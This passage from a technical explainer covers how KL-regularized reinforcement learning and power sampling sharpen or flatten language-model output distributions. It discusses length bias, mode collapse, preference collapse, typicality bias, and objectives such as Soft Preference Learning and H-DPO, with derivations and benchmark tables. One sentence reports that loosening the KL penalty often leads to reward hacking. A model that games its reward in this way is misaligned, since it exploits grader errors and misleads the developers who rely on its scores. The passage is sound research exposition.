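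The gains are less dependable on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. On 90 problems from 2022–2024, accuracy was 10.0% with or without power sampling. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling raised accuracy from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always taking the most likely token did almost as well, at 13.3%. Across both sets, power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

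Mittal and colleagues also found that, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, power sampling scored slightly lower than ordinary sampling on AIME 2024 (27.6% against 29.5%). However, their sampler scored only 22.4% at α = 1, where a correct sampler would match ordinary sampling. The loss therefore seems to come from the implementation or its settings, and raising α recovered most of it.

### Faster samplers

MCMC is slow partly because it picks positions to revise at random. In most places the next token is nearly certain, and regenerating from there changes little. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the revisions around high-entropy tokens, where several next tokens are plausible. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead uses sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many drafts in parallel and periodically replaces low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones. It reports accuracy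 comparable to MCMC at 7 to 40 times the speed.

Ji and colleagues instead estimate ζ by looking ahead. At each decision they take the eight most likely candidates, generate eight continuations of each, and average the continuations' probabilities raised to the power α − 1. They then apply a correction because a ratio of noisy averages is biased. In their slowest MCMC case, the time per prompt fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. MATH500 accuracy was at least as high:

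| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | MCMC, α = 4 | Look-ahead, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 36.2% | 36.6% | 42.4% | 46.4% |

Whole-response sharpening sometimes did worse than lowering the token temperature. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 43.0% at temperature 0.25 but 36.4% with look-ahead and 34.5% with MCMC. The look-ahead estimate can also depend almost entirely on one continuation, even when it averages over eight. At α = 4 it averages the cubes of the continuations' probabilities, so a continuation ten times as likely as another counts a thousand times as much. Shorter continuations reduce this problem, but the estimate then takes less of the future text into account.

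### Reweighting a batch of samples

A simpler method also handles a reward. Draw N complete responses from the reference, give each the weight

w(y) = exp((α − 1) · log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β)

and return one of them with probability proportional to its weight. The exponent is α − 1 because drawing from the reference has already supplied one factor of π_ref(y). Wang and colleagues derive this in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* as an extension of soft best-of-N, which is the case α = 1. As Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, explain, soft best-of-N returns a plain sample from the reference when β is very large and becomes ordinary best-of-N as β approaches 0.

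*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds the error. If π_N is the distribution of the returned response, then

KL(π* ‖ π_N) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N)

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N once N is large, but CV² can be enormous. For a reward between 0 and 1 at α = 1, it is at most sinh²(1/(2β)), which is 0.27 at β = 1 and about 5,500 at β = 0.1. With 16 samples, the bound is then 0.017 nats in the first case and 5.8 nats in the second.

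The likelihood term causes more trouble because it grows with length. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, each an independent choice between options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With α = 2 and no reward, each token multiplies 1 + CV² by 1.086, so it reaches about 7 × 10^17 after 500 tokens. This makes the bound useless for any practical N. The method fails too, because squaring the reference makes its most likely response more than 10^20 times as probable, whereas choosing among N draws can make a response at most N times as probable.

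*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting collapse. With α = 4 and candidates drawn at temperature 1, log-weights differed by about 37 nats over a block of 64 tokens. Sixteen candidates can usefully represent a range of only about log 16, or 2.8 nats, so one candidate received practically all the weight. Without a reward, reweighting then just returns the most likely of the N responses. Ji and colleagues tested that rule with 32 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got 68.4% on MATH500, no better than lowering the token temperature.

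Drawing the candidates at temperature 1/α removes most of the unevenness. Let q(y) be a response's probability at that temperature, and let Z_t be the sum of the powered next-token probabilities at position t, which is the number that token temperature divides by. Then

π_ref(y)^α = q(y) · Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T

and only the product of the Z_t remains as a weight. Each Z_t is near 1 where the model was confident and smaller where it was unsure. Combined with regular replacement of low-weight drafts, this change raised the effective share of candidates from 1 in 16 to between 39% and 64% in the training runs by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues.

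### Training toward the sharpened distribution

Fine-tuning can move the computation spent on sampling from everyday use to training, as Tomihari and Sato did by fine-tuning on stored samples. In the method of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, the model being trained writes candidate responses, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them under π_ref^α. The model then learns from its responses in proportion to their weights. At temperature 1, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 50.3% to 73.3% on 200 MATH500 problems. At temperature 0.25, a single response from the trained model scored 78.4% on a slightly larger set, compared with 79.2% for the original model with a 16-candidate sampler.

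The trained model may still be much less sharp than its target. To measure this, the same team fitted a line relating a model's token log-probabilities before and after training. A slope of 1 means no sharpening. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with α = 4 and a larger model as the scorer, had a slope of 2.02 on its own responses and 1.21 on the original model's responses. Token slopes measure whole-response sharpness only indirectly, but they suggest that an experiment's stated α can exceed the sharpening the model acquires.

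### Why sharpening favours short responses

Highly probable responses tend to be short because each additional token lowers the probability. Long responses are still not rare under the reference, because there are so many more of them. Raising the probabilities to a power above 1 shifts probability toward short responses, just as it lowered X's probability because X had three endings.

Suppose the reference policy ends its response early half the time and otherwise writes 100 more tokens, each chosen from two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Squaring the probability of each whole response multiplies the combined weight of the long responses by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for every extra token. Over 100 tokens the factor is 0.82^100, so the odds of a long response fall from even to about 1 in 400 million. Lowering the token temperature would leave the odds even, because it renormalizes the probabilities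 at every token. If a reward model overrates padding, sharpening whole responses offsets some of that error by favoring short ones, but it penalizes a long correct derivation just as heavily.

Mittal and colleagues traced a collapse in training to this preference. The Qwen runs toward maximum likelihood described earlier belong to a larger experiment, in which they trained two models toward that target and toward π_ref^α at several exponents, with no task reward. In the ordinary variable-length version, the log-probability stops at the end-of-response token. In the fixed-length version, the model always generates up to the token limit and the log-probability covers everything, so ending early saves nothing. Both versions grade only the text before the first end-of-response token. Accuracy on MATH-500 at the end of training was:

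| Training target | Llama-3.2-3B, variable | Llama-3.2-3B, fixed | Qwen2.5-3B, variable | Qwen2.5-3B, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.2% | 38.2% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| α = 1.25 | 38.5% | 45.7% | 61.7% | 62.1% |
| α = 2 | 17.6% | 46.4% | 61.3% | 61.2% |
| α = 4 | 9.2% | 44.7% | 19.8% | 61.2% |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 60.0% |

With fixed length, every setting ended with higher accuracy than the original model. With variable length, Llama had already lost more than half its accuracy at α = 2, while Qwen's accuracy did not collapse until α = 4. Poor optimization does not explain the collapse. Accuracy improved with partial progress toward π_ref^α, then fell with further progress. In a similar maximum-likelihood run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the training objective improved throughout while responses became shorter, and accuracy rose and then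 fell sharply. The variable-length Qwen run at α = 4 scored 63.4% at its best checkpoint before falling to 19.8%.

This may also explain why power sampling avoids the problem. Its responses on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. Ten local revisions per block probably leave the drafts far from the exact target, in which the preference for short responses would dominate. Mittal and colleagues likewise attribute the success of sharpening at inference time to its limited computation.

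### Averaging over tokens

The same problem arose in machine translation years earlier. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) lists the common remedies, including dividing a translation's log-probability by its length and adding a fixed reward for every word.

Dividing by length changes the target more than it may seem to. Suppose the likelihood bonus uses the average log-probability per token, multiplied by a typical length L to keep its overall size. The exponent on the reference becomes

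1 + (α − 1) · L/T

for a response of T tokens. With α = 2 and L = 500, that is 6 for a response of 100 tokens, 2 for 500 tokens and 1.5 for 1,000 tokens. The target is no longer a power of the reference, and it sharpens short responses much more than long ones. Without the factor L, a 500-token response would get an exponent of 1.002, which is hardly any sharpening.

Two responses with the same average now receive the same bonus regardless of length. *ReSPO* (2026) criticizes a similar step in GSPO, an RL method that takes the T-th root of the ratio between a response's probabilities under two policies. A short and a long response can then get equal weights even though their true ratios differ exponentially.

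Averaging can also turn the preference for brevity into a preference for predictable padding. Doubling a response's length with almost certain tokens, such as a repeated sentence, nearly halves its average negative log-probability per token. *REFA* (2024) shows that averaging can still reward cutting a response short, under some assumptions about how a model's certainty varies with length. The paper adds a separate term to control the probability of ending.

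A fixed reward γ per token changes only the balance between responses of different lengths. The target becomes π_ref(y)^α · exp(γT), so responses of equal length keep the odds that π_ref^α gives them. In the example above, γ = −log 0.82, or about 0.2, restores even odds between short and long. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use a similar correction in their sampler, reducing the weight of finished drafts at each step by the average amount that unfinished ones lose. In a controlled test, the weighted average length was 25.9 tokens below the unweighted average without the correction and 0.13 tokens above it with the correction. Strictly, the corrected sampler no longer targets π_ref^α, because that distribution itself favors short responses.

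No single γ suits every prompt, because models are more certain on some prompts than on others. Adding −log Z_t at each position would compensate exactly, but it would also cancel every factor that separates π_ref^α from q(y), so the target would become ordinary token-temperature sampling.

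## How unequal reference probabilities turn into lost diversity

Even without deliberate sharpening (α = 1), the target policy can give most good answers almost no probability. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that under common settings even a perfectly optimized policy would lack variety, so better training would not help. They use the log-odds formula, in which the odds between two responses depend only on their odds under the reference policy and their reward gap divided by β. They call a policy diverse only if it gives every high-reward response a high probability, which is a stricter standard than keeping whatever variety the reference had.

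### Equal rewards

When a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1, the odds between correct answers stay the same as under the reference policy, and only sharpening widens them. If the reference policy makes one correct answer 15 times as likely as another, it stays 15 times as likely for any positive β, however small.

The amount of diversity left after training therefore depends on the reference, and a tuned model can strongly favor one option. Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models asked to choose uniformly among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap between the options' logits exceeded 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. If such a model were the reference, an option 14 nats behind another would need 14β more reward to become equally likely after training, or 1.4 points at β = 0.1.

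### Unequal rewards

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference, but one has a reward 0.1 higher. The target favours it by 1.1 to 1 at β = 1, 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1, and 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the odds are about 10^43 to 1. A gap of 0.1 may be only reward-model error, in which case the error determines which answer the target favours. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus causes the same problem, because the target still divides reward gaps by a small coefficient.

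If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, exactly one β can make the two answers tie, provided the rarer one has the higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated policy that chooses among 100 tokens. One group of good tokens has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference, and another has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. They tie at

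β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

At β = 0.15, the formula favours the common tokens by 1.3 to 1. It favours the rare ones by 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.10 and by about 10 billion to 1 at β = 0.01. As the formula predicts, the trained policies switched from favouring common tokens to favouring rare ones between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The two groups stay within a factor of two of each other only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. With α = 2, the tie moves to β ≈ 0.066 and the range shrinks to 0.056–0.080, so a sharper reference makes the balance harder to hit. With many good answers, each pair ties at its own β, so no single β can balance them all. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation instead adjusts the rewards of good answers so that the answers tie.

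### Why forward KL does not restore variety

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL. Swapping its arguments gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference's samples and becomes very large if the policy almost stops producing something that the reference produces. Textbooks call the reverse KL "mode seeking" and the forward KL "mass covering", so switching to the forward KL seems like an easy way to preserve diversity.

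GX-Chen and colleagues object that these labels come from fitting a restricted shape, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence. In regularized training, moreover, changing the penalty changes the target itself. With a forward KL penalty, the target is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their reference odds, just as before.

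The forward KL softens the effect of unequal rewards. Suppose two answers are possible, equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.001, Λ is about 1.0005 and the odds are 200 to 1 in favor of the better answer. This is far milder than 10^43 to 1, but the slightly worse answer still appears only 0.5% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) likewise show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias that a policy inherits from its reference.

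*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the divergence a larger role. RL often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. According to Dymetman, the paper identifies reverse KL as a primary cause and reports that forward KL and related alternatives improved both measures. That finding is compatible with the formula above, which describes only the exact optimum. A forward penalty still counts answers that the policy has nearly stopped producing, which could slow a collapse in a network that never reaches the optimum.

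### Training a model to answer 1 or 2

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on a language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number in the required format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several random seeds and several values of β, including 0.001 and 0.03. Most runs learned to earn nearly the full reward, but all except one of the standard runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the starting model.

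The target policy alone does not explain this result. The exact optimum has the same odds of 1 versus 2 as the reference, so training should not have made those odds more extreme. It also should not have made 2 the more likely answer, which happened in a minority of runs. The network could produce both answers, since many runs with adjusted rewards ended with a nearly even split.

A more likely explanation is that a small β does little to keep the odds between valid answers close to the reference's. Suppose 70% of the reference's valid answers are 1. A policy that always answers 1 scores only β · ln(1/0.7) lower than one that keeps the 70–30 split. That is 0.0004 points of reward at β = 0.001 and 0.01 at β = 0.03, and training noise can easily exceed such differences.

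The same paper also reports a milder result. After Qwen3-1.7B was trained on open-ended chat prompts with two standard RL methods, the average number of distinct kinds of answer among ten responses went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, both changes within the margin of error. A measure of how much the responses differed in meaning fell by about 12%, while variety in wording rose. KL-regularized training therefore does not always collapse onto a single answer.

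### What happens as the penalty vanishes

Because all fully correct policies tie at β = 0, the outcome there depends on the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this path for an idealized policy that picks one outcome from a list and follows the exact gradient of expected reward:

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁ · a₁ − p₂ · a₂

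Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Two correct answers have the same advantage, which is positive as long as the policy still makes mistakes. The likelier answer's lead in probability grows because training samples it, and so reinforces it, more often.

According to the paper, collapse is inevitable, but with equal rewards it can be slow because the advantage shrinks as accuracy rises. If a policy starts out right half the time and splits its correct answers 60–40, solving the equation gives a split of about 83–17 by the time it is right 99% of the time. Real training uses finite samples, so the rarer answer can get ahead early by chance, and the same mechanism then favours it. This could explain the runs that settled on 2. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues on a grid with four symmetrical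 high-reward regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus.

When β is small but positive, a policy can also collapse because it cannot represent the target exactly. Dymetman trained such a policy to write one of 27 possible three-token strings, where a string is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot match the last token to the first directly, but it can learn to repeat a token. The reference restricted to correct strings has about seven effective choices. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three strings that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. A policy that could represent the target exactly also collapsed when training started from the reference at a small β, although starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced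 the problem.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the target does not need a very small β. If the reference is correct with probability A, Dymetman shows that the target is correct with probability μ when

1/β = log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − A)/A]

If the reference is right 10% of the time, β ≈ 0.15 makes the target right 99% of the time. If the reference is right once in a million tries, β ≈ 0.054 is enough to reach 99%. In the first case, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.001 can add at most one percentage point of accuracy, and it makes the incentive to preserve the reference's variety 150 times weaker. A developer might still choose a smaller β because training reaches high rewards faster, but the small gain in accuracy at the exact optimum is little reason to do so.

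### Telling the causes apart

Suppose the reference makes answer A ten times as likely as answer B. The table shows the odds of A to B under the exact target when their rewards are equal and when B's reward is 0.05 higher.

| β | Equal rewards, α = 1 | Equal rewards, α = 2 | B scores higher, α = 1 | B scores higher, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 : 1 | 100 : 1 | 6 : 1 | 61 : 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 : 1 | 100 : 1 | 1 : 15 | 1 : 1.5 |
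| 0.001 | 10 : 1 | 100 : 1 | 1 : 5 × 10^20 | 1 : 5 × 10^19 |

When A and B have equal rewards, their odds depend only on the reference and α. When B's reward is slightly higher, a small β practically eliminates A. Sharpening can preserve some variety in this case, because the reference gives A the higher probability. At β = 0.01, it reduces B's lead from 15:1 to 1.5:1.

To find out why a model has collapsed, one can compare the log-odds between equally rewarded answers before and after training. If they have not changed, the narrowness came from the reference. If they have all grown by roughly the same factor, the effective exponent is above 1. If the model consistently favors answers with marginally higher scores, β is probably too small for the precision of the reward. If runs with different random seeds settle on different answers, the training process is the cause, since the exact target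 is the same for every seed.

### Preference collapse

Reward gaps do not always measure quality. In training on human feedback, they may reflect how many people prefer one answer to another. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model should reproduce these proportions in its answers. They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which minority preferences virtually disappear.

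One of the paper's example prompts is "Please suggest a drink." Suppose that 51% of people prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea, a reward gap of 0.04. If the reference suggests both equally often, the target suggests coffee 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. If the reference suggests coffee nine times as often as tea, the target suggests coffee 90% of the time even at β = 1. The reward model is perfectly accurate in all these cases, so improving it would not restore the lost diversity.

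In the general formula, matching people's preferences requires α = 0 and β = 1. Xiao and colleagues' method replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Because α = 0 lets in gibberish, they apply the method only to responses that resemble natural language. They measured the KL divergence between the tuned model and the preferences implied by the reward model, where 0 is a perfect match. Standard training gave 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. Their method lowered these to 1.57 and 0.68, so more than half of the divergence remained in both models.

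### Typicality bias

Human raters can also sharpen the reference without anyone intending it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar-sounding text, a tendency that they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things that they have often encountered and can process easily. Leaving out a noise term that does not depend on the response, they model the learned reward as

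r(y) = r_true(y) + w · log π_ref(y)

where w measures the strength of the bias. The added term acts like the likelihood bonus that sharpens a reference, so at α = 1 the target becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Typicality bias therefore raises the effective exponent on the reference probabilities from 1 to 1 + w/β. If w = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, and odds of 10 to 1 between two equally good answers become 100 to 1. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the exponent to 11 and the odds to 10^11 to 1. Without the bias, the odds would stay at 10 to 1 for any β.

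*Verbalized Sampling* estimates w using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tests whether the more likely response got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates are 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

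For a response of T tokens, the effective exponent α is 1 + w/(βT), because the estimate w = 0.57 uses the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With 200 tokens, α is 1.03 at β = 0.1, 1.3 at β = 0.01 and 3.9 at β = 0.001. Omitting the division by T would give 6.7 at β = 0.1. Even an exponent of 1.03 can matter, because whole responses differ so much in probability. At β = 0.1, a 200-token response whose tokens are on average 0.5 nats likelier than another's gains an additional factor of 17 in its odds over the other.

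Some of the estimated bias toward typical text may also be a reasonable preference. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and if typical text is clearer, raters should find it more helpful. But collecting more ratings would not remove any real bias. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward would include the raters' taste for conventional text.

A model that gives the same answer every time may still be able to produce many others. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses and the probability of each, instead of one response, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. By their measure, this recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

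### Is collapse a defect?

Korbak and colleagues, who proposed the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, consider it a flaw that pure reward maximization leads to a single best output, even when the reward is perfect. Other alignment researchers disagree, arguing that the best action is not random and that a model should give whichever output looks best given what it knows. If variety is valuable, they would include it in the reward. For example, someone who wants ten attempts at a problem could reward each attempt for succeeding where the previous ones failed, so ten copies of the same answer would score badly. In their view, staying close to the distribution of web text is a crude substitute for specifying what one wants.

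The drink example supports this objection when the model is giving one-off advice. Suppose 90% of people prefer coffee and the model knows nothing else about the user. Always suggesting coffee pleases 90% of users, while suggesting coffee and tea in proportion to their popularity pleases only 82%. The 1-or-2 test also fits the objection, because the prompt asked for a uniform choice but a policy that always answered 1 received full reward. No reward that scores one response at a time can directly measure whether choices are uniform, so the problem may be the reward rather than the policy's concentration on one answer.

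Defenders of the penalty reply that this approach requires a trustworthy reward. If people never learn to grade complex qualities such as truthfulness reliably, the highest-scoring output may rank first because of an error in the reward. A policy that always gives that output repeats the error every time, whereas staying close to existing text limits how much the policy can exploit it. Typicality bias is a mild example. Two jokes may be equally funny, but the reward ranks the more familiar one higher, and a policy trained with a small β would tell only that one.

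The disagreement also depends on what the model is for. A decision-maker needs only one good action and loses nothing by ignoring equally good alternatives, but a model that simulates people or predicts events has to get the probabilities right. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80. A model that always names the more popular dish wouldn't show how large the minority is.

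Preserving variety during training is useful even when the goal is a single best answer. A policy that settles on one answer too early rarely samples the alternatives, so it may never find a better one.

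## Training objectives that control diversity separately from closeness to the reference

In ordinary KL-regularized training, the coefficient β sets both how spread out the policy is and how strongly training penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference, so adjusting one changes the other. *SAGE* (2026) reviews work that loosens or removes the penalty in training with answer checkers, and reports that doing so can widen coverage but often leads to reward hacking or lower single-attempt accuracy. Several recent objectives control the two effects separately, either by splitting the KL penalty into two terms or by changing the rewards of good answers.

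### Two terms inside the KL penalty

The KL divergence contains the two terms introduced earlier as an entropy bonus and a likelihood bonus:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses. Giving the entropy a weight h and the cross-entropy a weight c turns the training objective into

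E[r(y)] + h · H(π) − c · H(π, π_ref)

The standard objective is the case h = c. The same derivation as before gives the optimum:

π*(y) ∝ exp([r(y) + c · log π_ref(y)] / h) = π_ref(y)^(c/h) · exp(r(y)/h)

So β = h and α = c/h. The sum in square brackets, which contains c but not h, ranks the responses. A response that is ten times rarer than another under the reference needs c · ln 10 more reward to tie with it, whatever h is. The entropy weight h only sets how strongly the policy concentrates on the top of that ranking. Changing h alone is therefore the same as tempering the finished policy, while changing c can reorder the responses.

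Some developers already use this split, though not by that name, when they add an entropy bonus to an ordinary KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same target for this combined objective. Coefficients of 0.1 on both the penalty and the bonus give h = 0.2 and c = 0.1, which flattens the reference to α = ½.

### Soft Preference Learning

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the split to flatten the target by setting h above c. They call the ratio h/c the global temperature, which is 1/α in the notation used here. They report that their entropy weights are orders of magnitude larger than the entropy bonuses usual in RL.

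Their method, Soft Preference Learning, can train directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. Solving the formula for the target gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = h · log π*(y) − c · log π_ref(y) + h · log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of the rejected response y_l from that of the preferred response y_w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y_w is then

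σ(h · log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − c · log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training maximizes the average logarithm of this probability over the dataset. Setting h = c recovers DPO, so the change to existing code is a single coefficient.

Slocum and colleagues motivate the method with an example in which 80% of a population prefers one answer and 20% prefers another, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 4. If the reference makes both answers equally likely, the standard target at β = 0.1 raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, and so produces the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Setting h = 1 would lower that to 80%.

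They attribute this exaggeration to the KL penalty, but standard training at β = 1 would also return 80–20 here. Separate weights h and c matter when the reference probabilities differ. If the reference favours one of two equally rewarded answers by 1,000 to 1, standard training at β = 1 leaves those odds unchanged, whereas h = 1 with c = 0.1 reduces them to 2 to 1.

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the best settings were far from proportional representation. A global temperature of 1.1 with c = 0.1 turns an 80–20 split into about 300,000 to 1, and a global temperature of 2 turns it into about 1,000 to 1. They suggest that noise in the preference data may be one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the datasets, and favouring the majority removes some random error, as taking a vote would.

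### What flattening did to Mistral-7B

To test diversity, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences between chat replies, with c = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three measures of diversity (distance between text embeddings, logical disagreement and variety of content) against each of three measures of quality (win rate on a chat benchmark, reward-model score and likelihood under the reference). On all nine plots, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than standard DPO sampled at higher token temperatures. On six of the nine, it also beat DPO combined with samplers that cut off unlikely tokens.

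In the printed sample stories, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia when asked for two sentences about a doctor and a relative. At a token temperature of 1.4, one story broke down into fragments of code, while at a global temperature of 2 the names varied and the text stayed mostly readable. However, every DPO baseline used a penalty of 0.1. Raising the global temperature lowers α and raises β together, so separating their effects would require a comparison with standard DPO at a larger β.

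Flattening also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On the multiple-choice benchmarks TruthfulQA and MMLU, standard DPO made calibration worse than it was before preference training. Raising the global temperature reversed this, and high enough temperatures gave better calibration than the starting model's, with similar accuracy.

The results on mathematics are more mixed. Slocum and colleagues drew 128 solutions to each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one was correct. They rated the difficulty of problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by how many attempts another model needed, and called those that took more than 64 attempts hard. For MATH, a harder benchmark, they used the benchmark's own difficulty levels.

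| Problems | Samples | Standard DPO | Token temperature 1.1 | Global temperature 1.1 | Global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| GSM8K, easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| GSM8K, medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
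| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

On hard GSM8K problems with 128 samples, a global temperature of 1.1 scored almost 10 points higher than standard training, but a temperature of 1.2 scored nearly 6 points lower. Standard training did better on medium problems at every number of samples, and it was well ahead on easy problems until nearly all of them were solved. The advantage also depended on the sampler. With min-p sampling, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one, standard DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

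The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success per attempt. On an easy problem, lowering p from 34% to 24% has almost no effect on the chance of solving it within 128 attempts. On a hard problem, raising p from 0.2% to 0.4% increases that chance from 23% to 40%. Flattening can therefore lower the average p across a mixed set of problems and still increase the number solved. This happened on the hard GSM8K set, where the flattened model was right slightly less often per attempt but solved more of the problems.

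### H-DPO: the same split used to sharpen

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the same loss but mostly used it in the opposite direction, with h below c. They motivate their method, H-DPO, with the example of fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of two. When the two peaks are close together, minimizing the ordinary KL divergence produces a wide curve that puts much of its probability in the valley between them, and lowering h concentrates the curve on one peak. As noted earlier, this kind of example applies only loosely to a flexible language model.

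The experiments followed the recipe for Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, with c = 0.01 and h between 0.008 and 0.012. The table converts these settings to α and β and gives scores averaged over three training runs. Entropy is per token at temperature 1.

| Training | α | β | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1 | 0.01 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
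| H-DPO | 1.05 | 0.0095 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| H-DPO | 1.11 | 0.009 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| H-DPO | 1.25 | 0.008 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |
| Standard DPO, smaller β | 1 | 0.009 | 25.1 | 26.4 | 31.9 | 59.5 | – |

Mild sharpening improved the scores on word problems, programming, multiple-choice questions and instruction following. The gains were small, and the gain on GSM8K was about the size of the reported uncertainty. By α = 1.25, the programming score had fallen below that of standard DPO.

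Omura and colleagues added the last row to check whether a smaller β would do as well. They don't point out that, after the conversion, this row and the α = 1.11 row have the same β and differ only in α, so comparing them isolates the effect of α. The sharper reference scored higher on all four tests, by 0.4 to 3.7 points.

The scores come from sampling at token temperatures of 0 or 0.1, which makes the gain over the first row harder to explain. Lowering h alone doesn't change how the exact target ranks whole responses, so its most likely response stays the same. The improvement must come from choosing tokens one at a time or from how training approximates the target.

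### Why both directions can help

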